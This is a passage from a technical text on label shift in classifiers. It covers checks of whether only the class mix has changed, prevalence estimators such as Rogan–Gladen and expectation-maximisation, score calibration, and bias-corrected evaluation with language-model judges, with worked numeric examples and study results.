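von Schrottenberg, Toussaint and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires*, found a much clearer failure. They studied two questionnaires that together screen for somatic symptom disorder, in which people have distressing physical symptoms and excessive thoughts or worries about them. In a German psychosomatic clinic where 56% of the patients studied had the disorder, the recommended cut-offs had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 70%. With these values, at least 30% of any population should test positive. Among 420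 patients in five Bavarian general practices, only 38 did, or 9%.

Sampling error does not explain this. Even if specificity were 77%, its upper confidence limit, at least 23% of patients should have tested positive. The researchers conclude that specificity is higher and sensitivity lower in general practice, although only the higher specificity follows from the arithmetic. The patients were easy to classify as negative, with a median score of 10 on one questionnaire, far below its cut-off of 23.

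The researchers also tried lower cut-offs from a study of hospital outpatients in China, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 80%. With these, 23% of the patients tested positive, which is within the permitted range and implies a prevalence of 7%. But a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85% would also produce 23% positive tests if the prevalence were between 18% and 19%. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that only the class mix has changed, because the share of positive tests alone cannot determine sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

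### Checking the whole distribution of scores

Scores contain more information than flags. Under label shift, the deployment scores are a mixture of the two development distributions, one for positives and one for negatives, and the prevalence is the weight on the positives. The same weight has to fit at every score. Suppose the running example's classifier flags cases that score at least 0.5, and its scores fall into three bands as follows:

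| Score | Development positives | Development negatives | Expected at 2% prevalence | Seen in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4% | 80% | 78.5% | 63.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6% | 15% | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| 0.5 or more | 90% | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

In deployment, 30% of cases fall in the middle band. No mixture of 6% and 15% can give 30%, so something other than the class mix has changed. The flag rate of 6.7% does not reveal this change on its own.

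Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, show that a version of this condition can be tested. They also show that estimating the class mix from a classifier's scores doesn't require full label shift, only that the scores keep the same distribution within each class. For example, a new scanner that darkens the edges of every image doesn't affect the estimate if the classifier ignores the edges.

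Like the flag-rate check, the mixture check can pass even when something other than the class mix has changed. In the example with a single feature, covariate shift produced data that fitted a mixture perfectly. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) likewise notes that a test for a changed class mix can use a change in the features as evidence only if the features within each class have kept their distribution.

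Another check uses the AUC, which normally requires labels to calculate. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes an "implied" AUC that requires only calibrated scores. A case with a score of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative, and these fractions give a distribution of scores for each class. Under label shift, the implied AUC stays the same once the scores have been adjusted to the new class mix, so if it differs, the shift is not label shift.

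In the table above, the development AUC is 0.946, counting ties within a band as half. Adjusting the scores to a prevalence of 2% and applying them to the deployment cases gives an implied AUC of 0.935. This difference of 0.011 is easy to overlook, even though the excess in the middle band is obvious. Because the AUC summarizes the whole distribution in one number, it is better used alongside the mixture check than in place of it.

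### Looking at the features themselves

Some changes are hard to detect from the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues created known shifts in public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by resampling them. Comparing scores worked best for detecting changes in prevalence. But in sets of 250 mammography exams, it detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, and on chest X-rays it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. Comparing image features extracted by a separate neural network detected at least 80% of the scanner changes, whichever trained network they used to extract them.

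They combine the two comparisons in a procedure for naming the kind of shift:

1. Test whether the scores or the image features differ between development and deployment.
2. If they do, estimate the prevalence in deployment and resample the development data to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to prevalence.
4. If it remains, something about the images has changed. If the scores differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

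The researchers report that this distinguished the three cases accurately in their experiments. Step 2 is its weak point because the method for estimating prevalence itself assumes label shift. If a new scanner raises every score, the prevalence estimate will be too high, and the resampled data will have the wrong class mix.

A change in the images affects the error rate only if it changes the scores within a class. The overall distribution of scores is an imperfect check for this, because it could stay almost the same even if positives scored lower and negatives scored higher.

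### Evidence that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether performance within each class stays fixed. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence and compared the odds of a correct result with those in the lowest quarter:

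| Prevalence within the meta-analysis | Odds ratio for detecting a positive | Odds ratio for clearing a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |

Tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity where disease was more common. As a rough illustration, suppose the running example moved from the highest-prevalence quarter to the lowest. Its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 86%, and its specificity would rise from 95% to 97.6%. At 2% prevalence, the error rate would be 2.6%, about half of the 5.1% predicted under label shift, and the PPV would be 42% instead of 27%. The flag rate would be 4.1%, so such a shift could produce the suspicious 4% in the flag-rate check.

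An earlier and much smaller analysis, *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013), found a less regular pattern. Prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, the pooled fall in specificity was between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence.

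Prevalence probably does not cause these differences directly. Most diseases vary in severity, and people near the border between sick and healthy are the hardest to classify. A specialist clinic sees more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Its healthy patients are also harder to identify as healthy, because another doctor suspected disease and referred them. Researchers call this the spectrum effect. It violates the label shift assumption, because the kinds of cases within each class have changed.

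Part of the association may have other causes. Murad and colleagues acknowledge that studies may have used different thresholds or imperfect reference diagnoses. A letter in CMAJ, which published their analysis, suggests that settings with low prevalence require very high specificity. If users there choose stricter tests or thresholds, sensitivity falls and specificity rises even if the patients are the same. That part of the effect would not apply to a classifier with a fixed threshold.

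The analysis also excluded studies that recruited positives and negatives separately, as the developers in the running example did, so its odds ratios shouldn't be used to correct a classifier like theirs. In a balanced test set, the difficulty of the negatives depends on where the developers found them. Using healthy volunteers is likely to make the specificity too high for a clinic full of patients with similar complaints, while deliberately collecting confusing cases is likely to make it too low for routine use.

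### Changes in labelling practice

The cases can also stay the same while the labels change. Ianatchkova defines annotation shift as a change in the probability of an assigned label given the true state. For example, two hospitals may use different cutoffs between mild and moderate arthritis. The two definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham had a similar effect.

None of the checks above can detect a new labelling rule, because it leaves the images, scores and flag rate unchanged. Ianatchkova trains a model at each of two sites and tests it at the other. If one site grades more severely, its model will tend to grade too high at the other site, and the other site's model will tend to grade too low at the first. In experiments on synthetic data and hip X-rays, this asymmetry differed from the patterns that changes in prevalence or image acquisition produced. The method requires labels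 from both sites, and Ianatchkova presents it as a way to judge whether annotation shift is plausible, not as proof. An easier precaution is to ask, before deployment, who will assign the labels and by what definition.

### Class mixes that shift differently by subgroup

When label shift is too strong an assumption, the weaker assumption of conditional probability shift, proposed by Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, may be enough. It lets the class mix change differently in different subgroups. Let Y be the class, Z the features that define the subgroups, such as age, and X the remaining features. They assume that P(Y | Z) changes while P(X | Y, Z) stays the same, so sick people of a given age have the same symptoms as before.

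In their example, 20% of people aged up to 40 and 40% of older people have a disease in the development data. In deployment, the figures are 10% and 50%. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall prevalence is 30% in both datasets, so a check of the overall class mix would find no change. If a classifier detects the disease in 80% of the younger people who have it and 95% of the older ones, its sensitivity is 90% in the development data, where a third of the people with the disease are young, but 92.5% in deployment, where only a sixth are.

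Differences between subgroups can be much larger than this. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

Under conditional probability shift, one can run the flag-rate and mixture checks, and later the corrections, separately within each subgroup. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested a model of this kind on synthetic data and hospital records. Its advantage over label-shift methods was clearest when the class mix changed within subgroups but not overall. Splitting the data into subgroups leaves a smaller sample for each estimate. If a third of the 200 positives in the running example are young, the sensitivity for young people is estimated from about 67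 cases.

Tasche (2023) examines two other weak assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*. Sparse joint shift is slightly broader than conditional probability shift, because it also covers changes in the sizes of the subgroups alone. Factorizable joint shift requires only that, for each combination of features and class, the ratio of new to old probability is the product of a factor that depends on the features and a factor that depends on the class. In the paper on recalibration, Tasche notes that factorizable joint shift can fit any distribution of deployment features at a given prevalence. Unlabelled data therefore cannot refute this assumption or determine the prevalence under it.

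### What happens when the assumption is wrong

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured how a wrong assumption about the shift affects estimates of the class mix. They trained classifiers on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics to separate positive from negative reviews, then estimated the share of positive reviews in new samples of 500. The table compares two of their six methods. One averages the scores. The other, SLD, assumes label shift and alternates between adjusting the scores and re-estimating the class mix. The figures are average errors in the estimated share of positive reviews, in percentage points.

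| Change between training and use | Averaging the scores | SLD |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift of 20 to 30 points | 8 to 9 | 2 |
| Share of books up 50 points, prevalence still 50% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Only electronics to only books, prevalence still 50% | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Share of books up 50 points, prevalence from 50% to 75% | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Only electronics to only books, prevalence from 50% to 75% | 21.3 | 23.6 |

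SLD was far better under label shift, and it still worked when the products changed moderately, as long as the class mix changed too. When only the products changed, it estimated a change in class mix that had not happened, and in the extreme case it was wrong by 20 points. When the products changed completely and the prevalence also rose from 50% to 75%, neither method was usable.

The researchers also varied the number of positive reviews from one product category while keeping the other groups fixed. This made the methods that correct for label shift less accurate, and correcting could be worse than not correcting. If the categories had counted as separate classes, the change would have been ordinary label shift, so it matters whether anyone has recorded the subgroup. All six methods got worse when the researchers changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive, as one would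 expect when the labelling rule changes.

González and colleagues conclude that no general method reliably identifies the type of shift in real applications. When the causal story is doubtful or a check fails, the remedy is to label some deployment cases. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a way to test an already proposed correction as labels arrive a few at a time. The test can confirm that the correction is consistent with the labels so far, but it does not measure the size of the shift.

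## Estimating the class mix in deployment without labels

So far, every prediction for the running example has been based on a known prevalence of 2%. In a real deployment, someone has to estimate the prevalence from unlabeled cases.

### Outside sources

Existing records, such as disease registries, settled fraud claims and past audits, may already show how often a class occurs. For example, if a hospital reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen cases last year and found 20 positives, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence would be 1.3% to 3.1%.

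An existing prevalence figure is enough if it counts the same kind of case, uses the same definition of a positive and comes from a population that has not changed since. These conditions often don't hold. At Mass General Brigham, for example, the prevalence of sepsis depended on how it was defined. A cancer registry covers the residents of a region, but a hospital's classifier is applied only to people who came in with a complaint. An audit that covered only flagged cases measured the PPV and left out every positive the classifier missed.

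How precise the prevalence estimate must be depends on its use. If prevalence in the running example is between 1% and 4%, the error rate is between 5.05% and 5.2%, so a rough estimate is enough to predict it. But the PPV ranges from 15% to 43% over the same interval, so predicting it takes a more precise estimate.

Without a suitable outside figure, the class mix has to be estimated from the classifier's output on the deployment cases. The methods for doing this assume label shift, so they are only as reliable as the earlier checks of that assumption. They are also useful when an outside figure exists, because a large disagreement between the estimate and the outside figure suggests that one of them rests on a wrong assumption.

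### Why counting flags is biased

The flag rate, the obvious estimate of prevalence, can be biased. In the running example it is 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%, because false alarms add far more cases to the count than missed positives remove. A larger sample would reduce the random error but not this bias.

The two kinds of mistake cancel at one particular prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it for any classifier:

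break-even prevalence = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

In the example, the flag rate equals the prevalence when the prevalence is 0.05/0.15, or one third. The flag rate overstates the prevalence below that point and understates it above. On the balanced test set, the flag rate was 47.5% and the prevalence 50%, so counting flags would have seemed fairly accurate to the developers.

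### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flag-rate check rests on the formula flag rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × J, where J is Youden's J. Solving it for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, in an article on screening tests. Computer scientists often call the method adjusted count. In the example, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.017/0.85 = 2%, the true value. The numerator subtracts the 5% of cases that the classifier would flag even if none were positive. Dividing by 0.85 is necessary because each percentage point of prevalence raises the flag rate by only 0.85 points.

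### How uncertain the corrected estimate is

The answer is exactly right only because the calculation used the true specificity. The developers measured it on 200 negatives, of which the classifier flagged 10, and the 95% confidence interval for such a result runs from about 91% to 97%. Small differences within that range matter a great deal:

| True specificity | Prevalence implied by a flag rate of 6.7% |
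|---|---|
| 91% | −2.8% |
| 93% | −0.4% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 4.3% |

A prevalence cannot be negative, so the estimates in the first two rows count as zero. The data are therefore consistent with any prevalence from zero to nearly 5%.

A proper interval also has to include the uncertainty in the flag rate and the sensitivity. With n deployment cases, m₀ labelled negatives and m₁ labelled positives, the variance of the estimate is approximately

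[flag rate × (1 − flag rate)/n + (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + prevalence² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Lee and colleagues use an interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel developed from this formula for disease surveys. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate the sensitivity and the specificity, and about two of each to the flag count. These additions make the interval more reliable in small samples. For the running example with 10,000 deployment cases, the interval runs from 0 to 5.0%.

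Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for about 97% of the variance in the prevalence estimate, so running the classifier on another 100,000 unlabelled cases would hardly narrow the interval. To estimate the prevalence to within one percentage point, the developers would need about 3,700 labelled negatives instead of 200, and these would have to resemble the negatives in deployment.

If the budget for labels is fixed, it helps to divide it unequally. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, for example ten cases of each class, and then using the ratio

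m₀/m₁ = (1/flag rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity))

In the example, the rule gives about ten negatives for each positive. With 400 labels, the margin of error would shrink from 3.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The rule is an approximation for classifiers that are nearly always right. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 36 negatives for each positive, but this would leave only 11 positives for measuring sensitivity.

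### More than two classes

With several classes, a list of predicted shares replaces the single flag rate, and a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. Let C be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the classifier assigns to class i. Let q be the list of true class shares in deployment and μ the list of predicted shares. Then μ = Cq, so q = C⁻¹μ. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

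Black box shift estimation is a version of the same method that estimates weights, each the ratio of a class's share in deployment to its share in development. It replaces C by a matrix of joint frequencies, such as the 45% of all test cases that are positive and flagged. For the running example, the equations are

0.450 × w(positive) + 0.025 × w(negative) = 0.067

0.050 × w(positive) + 0.475 × w(negative) = 0.933

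The solution is a weight of 0.04 for positives and 1.96 for negatives. Multiplying each by the development share of 50% gives estimated deployment shares of 2% and 98%. The method is called "black box" because it needs only the classifier's outputs, so the model's inner workings can be unknown.

The matrix must be invertible, just as J must not be zero. If the classifier treats two classes identically, no amount of data can show how their combined share splits between them. If it barely distinguishes them, small errors in the matrix produce large errors in the estimates, including negative weights, which the method sets to zero. A later variant, regularized learning under label shifts, counters this by pulling the weights towards 1, the value that means a class's share has not changed.

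### Expectation-maximisation on the scores

Counting flags treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe its steps:

1. Start with the class mix of the development data as the estimate.
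2. Adjust every deployment score to the current estimate. With two classes, this means multiplying the odds of each score by the odds of the estimated prevalence and dividing by the odds of the development prevalence.
3. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Step 2 is the expectation step and step 3 the maximisation step, which give the method its name, often shortened to EM.

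Suppose that a classifier developed on balanced data gives five deployment cases the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. In the first round, the estimate is 0.50, so the scores don't change. Their average, 0.40, becomes the estimate for the second round. The estimated odds are now 0.40/0.60, so every score's odds shrink by a third. For example, the score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which fall to 1.0, so the score becomes 0.5. The new average is 0.34.

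| Original score | Adjusted to 0.50 | Adjusted to 0.40 | Adjusted to 0.34 | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The estimate changes less with each round and settles at 0.27. The first average of 0.40 was too high because each original score is based on the assumption that half of all cases are positive. Low scores suggest that this assumption is wrong, and each round further reduces its effect.

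The estimate settles at the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The estimate can still be very uncertain. With only five cases, a 95% interval based on the likelihood would run from 0 to almost 0.9.

In the running example, the three score bands (below 0.2, 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.5 or more) have calibrated scores of about 0.05, 0.29 and 0.95 on balanced data. At a true prevalence of 2%, the average score in deployment is 14%, which is even further off than the flag rate. Expectation-maximisation starts from that average, and repeating its steps brings the estimate down to 2%.

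### Why the scores have to be calibrated

Expectation-maximisation treats every score as a correct probability, so errors in the scores become errors in the estimate. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) analyse a classifier that gives only two scores, a high one and a low one that add up to 1, in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Suppose such a classifier is right on 92.5% of each class. On balanced data, its calibrated scores would be 0.925 and 0.075, but like many neural networks it is overconfident and reports 0.99 and 0.01. At a prevalence of 2%, it gives the high score to 9.2% of cases, and expectation-maximisation converges to a prevalence estimate of (0.092 − 0.01)/0.98 = 8.4%.

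This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with 99% in place of the true sensitivity and specificity. If the classifier is overconfident, the method in effect assumes a better confusion matrix than the real one, so it subtracts too few false positives. The error grows with the miscalibration and the size of the shift. It would be zero if the deployment population were balanced too, so testing the method on balanced data would not reveal it.

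The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scores on labelled development data that the classifier was not trained on. Temperature scaling is the simplest method. A neural network computes a number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same constant, T, before this conversion. The developers choose the T that makes the resulting probabilities best fit the labels. With two classes, a T of 2 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.91.

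However, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling cannot correct a classifier's bias towards one class. Alexandari and colleagues found such biases on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After temperature scaling, the average scores differed from the true class shares even on new data with an unchanged class mix. Expectation-maximisation would then estimate a shift that had not occurred.

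Their remedy, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a constant bᵢ to the logit zᵢ of each class i:

score for class i = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ)

With two classes, this is Platt scaling, an older method. Vector scaling also replaces the common T with a separate multiplier for each class. Both methods reduced the leaning substantially, but vector scaling without the added constants did not.

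For the development class mix in step 1, Alexandari and colleagues use the average calibrated score on the held-out development data rather than the more natural choice, the share of each class among the labels. They proved that only the average score makes the method estimate no change when there is none. With the labelled shares, they saw poor and even harmful results when the calibration lacked class constants. With the constants, the choice matters little, because fitting them makes the average scores equal the labelled shares on the calibration data.

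Calibration still requires labelled negatives. In the running example, only 10 of the 200 development negatives scored 0.5 or more, and both the calibration of high scores and the estimate of specificity depend on those 10 cases.

### Distribution matching

The confusion-matrix methods and expectation-maximisation are both forms of distribution matching. They summarise each case, measure how the summary is distributed within each class in the development data, and look for the class mix that reproduces the summary's distribution in deployment. Garg and colleagues show that the confusion-matrix methods use the predicted class as the summary, while expectation-maximisation with calibrated scores uses the whole score.

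In the running example, the three score bands could serve as the summary. The mixture check tests whether one prevalence fits all the bands, and distribution matching picks the prevalence that fits them best. Other versions of distribution matching compare the features directly, but tend to need more data when each case has many features.

All of these methods require that no class's distribution be a mixture of the others. Otherwise, several class mixes would fit the deployment data equally well.

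Deployment data may also contain cases that belong to none of the known classes, such as blank images. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) proves that their share of the data limits how much such cases can harm the maximum-likelihood estimate, however strange they are. This is reassuring for common classes but less so for rare ones. If blank images made up 1% of the running example's deployment cases and the classifier flagged all of them, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would rise from 2% to 3.1%.

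### How the methods compare

On standard image collections, expectation-maximisation with well-calibrated scores usually estimates the class mix more accurately than the confusion matrix does. Garg and colleagues measured a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. When they calibrated the scores using only the confusion matrix, expectation-maximisation did about as well as black box shift estimation. The gain therefore comes from detail in the scores that the confusion matrix leaves out.

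*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) introduced a method that treats the classifier's most confident predictions as correct and counts how many fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining cases from the most to the least confident, adjusts each one's scores to the class mix counted so far, and adds the highest-scoring class to the count. A final pass repeats the adjustment for all cases. Because the method counts only the highest-scoring class for each case, it depends less on the exact scores than expectation-maximisation does.

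The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for severe shifts, in which some classes nearly disappeared. The researchers used 2,500 labelled cases for calibration and for the confusion matrix. The figures are mean squared errors in the class weights, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With class constants | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted classes | 50.1 | – | – | – |
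| Regularized confusion matrix | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Incremental prior update | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Calibration hardly matters for the confusion matrix method, which measures the classifier's mistakes directly, but it matters a lot for the other two methods. Without class constants, they do worse than the confusion matrix method, but with vector scaling they do better by a factor of four or five.

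Correcting the predicted class counts can also make the estimate worse. When the shifts were mild and only 1,000 labelled cases were available, counting predicted classes had an error of 1.4, while the best correction had an error of 2.1. Counting had little bias under these mild shifts, and the corrections added noise from a poorly measured confusion matrix or calibration. A correction helps when the shift is large compared with that noise.

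The incremental update had the lowest errors with class constants, but its assumption that confident predictions are correct is doubtful for a rare class. In the running example, 73% of flags are false. The method counts 6.7% of cases as positive when applied to the three score bands. After it adjusts the scores to that prevalence, a flagged case still has a score of 0.56, so the final count is 6.7%, the same as without any correction. Finer scores would let it reject some of the weaker flags. Still, its success on ten classes that were equally common in development is little evidence that it would work for a class that makes up 2% of deployment.

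When a classifier has few labelled cases and its scores may be unreliable, the Rogan–Gladen formula or its matrix form is the safer choice, and its uncertainty interval is easy to calculate. Expectation-maximisation is better with enough labelled cases to calibrate the scores using a constant for each class. If the two estimates differ by more than their uncertainty, either the scores are miscalibrated or something other than the class mix has changed.

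### Language models as judges

Since 2025, the Rogan–Gladen formula has also been used to estimate the accuracy of language models. Developers often have one language model judge whether another's answers are correct, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge is a classifier, and a "positive" is a correct answer. The flag rate is the share of answers the judge accepts, and the prevalence is the tested model's true accuracy.

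Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Such a judge overstates any true accuracy below 75%. They gave it 1,000 answers to judge and used 200 human-labelled answers to measure its error rates. Confidence intervals based on the raw share of accepted answers almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should.

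They also asked whether those human labels would be more useful for grading a random sample of the answers directly. Their formula implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, using the judge can be better only when J is above 0.71, and then only for accuracies around 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was good enough, though one was on an easier benchmark. Direct labelling is also better in the running example. Labelling 400 random deployment cases would give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the prevalence, compared with 1.8 for the correction based on 400 development cases.

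#### When the class mix changes

Human-labelled answers often come from an older or deliberately balanced collection, so their share of correct answers can differ from that of the new ones. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators in this situation. Applied to the running example, with its balanced development data and a true prevalence of 2%, they give very different results:

| Estimator | What it assumes stays the same | Estimated prevalence |
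|---|---|---|
| Development prevalence | The class mix | 50% |
| Conditional calibration | PPV and NPV | 15.2% |
| Difference estimator | The average error of the flag rate | 9.2% |
| Flag rate | Nothing, but treats every flag as correct | 6.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 2.0% |

Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate assumes what label shift guarantees, that the classifier's true and false positive rates are the same in deployment as on the test set. The difference estimator, which prediction-powered inference uses, adds 2.5 points to the deployment flag rate because the flag rate on the test set was that far below the true share of positives. In deployment the flag rate is already above the true share, so the correction makes the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues also found in simulations that only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased when the two class mixes differed.

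#### When the judge is weak

This robustness comes with a variance that grows with 1/J², so halving J makes the interval about twice as wide. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using judges whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen formula were nearly useless, at 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals from more efficient methods, including a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

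Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar gap when they used the judge's numerical score instead of its yes-or-no verdict. They fitted a curve that gives the average human label at each score, and compared it with the Rogan–Gladen formula on 9,999 pairs of answers. The judge's average J was 0.41. The typical error was 0.004 with the curve and 0.061 with the formula at its best threshold, and the formula's intervals were nine times as wide. On a test of computer code, the judge's J was only 0.05, which would be too low for the formula to be useful.

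Neither comparison is a reason to abandon the correction under label shift. Chen and colleagues drew their labelled cases at random from the data they wanted to evaluate, so the class mix was the same in both. Landesberg and Narayan's curve gives the probability of a class at a given score, which changes with the class mix, just as the PPV does. They advise testing the curve on 50 to 200 new labels in each new setting. When the mix has changed and no such labels exist, expectation-maximisation can still use the full score while allowing for the change.

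#### When the judge treats two models differently

Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every model saves labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can go wrong. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges both ranked them the other way round, and the shared correction made the mistake much larger:

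| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True difference, Gemma 3 minus Qwen | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Difference in raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| 95% interval for the shared correction | −49.3 to −19.4 | −34.1 to −11.7 |

If both models share one sensitivity and one specificity, subtracting one corrected estimate from the other cancels the specificity term and leaves the raw difference divided by J. When J is positive, this can enlarge the difference but can't reverse its sign. Dividing the raw differences by the J measured on Qwen's answers reproduces both results in the table. The interval excludes zero because it accounts for sampling error but assumes that both models share the same J.

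Correcting separately for each model removed the false confidence. With Mistral Large as judge, the estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Tuned prediction-powered inference with labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the difference, at about 14 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with a confidence interval for that difference. In biology, the interval excluded zero for both judges, which would have been a clear warning. In mathematics, it included zero, yet the shared correction still produced estimated differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points when the true difference was +0.3. The same risk exists when a hospital group measures a classifier's sensitivity and specificity at one site and uses them to compare prevalence across all its sites.

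#### When the judge flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case that no correction could repair. An AI agent takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and an automatic gate was supposed to flag faulty conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity − 1, so the estimated prevalence of defects is zero or negative.

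The cause was in the software, where the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Nobody had connected it to the quality scores from the language model that judged the conversations. That model noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all 125. For defects of this kind, the gate's sensitivity was close to zero and its specificity close to one, so J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was also close to zero, and the formula became approximately zero divided by zero.

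Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing sets no limit on the true defect rate. This is correct when the gate's sensitivity is unknown. If the gate were known to catch 20% of faulty conversations, 0 flags in 100 would limit the defect rate, but only to 18.5% or less. Their other illustration also gives only a weak limit. If a gate flagged 10% of conversations and had a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true rate could be anywhere between 29% and 56%. The judge's notes would have been a better starting point than the gate, but someone would first have had to measure how often the notes were right.

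## Correcting the scores and the decision threshold

With an estimate of the new class mix, developers can correct a classifier's scores without retraining it. Under label shift, the correction is exact if the scores are calibrated on the development data and the estimate is right.

### The prior-odds correction

The odds calculation used earlier for flags also works for scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the prior odds, prevalence / (1 − prevalence), times a likelihood ratio, here how many times more common the case's features are among positives than among negatives. Label shift changes only the prior odds. To move a score to a new population, we therefore divide its odds by the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

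corrected odds = original odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the running example, the prior odds are 1 to 1 in the balanced development data and 1 to 49 in deployment, so the correction divides the odds of every score by 49. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. These fall to 9/49, or about 0.18, so the corrected score is about 0.16.

| Original score | Original odds | Corrected odds | Corrected score |
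|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2.02 | 0.67 |

The correction subtracts the same constant, 3.9, from the log odds of every score. This doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUC stays the same.

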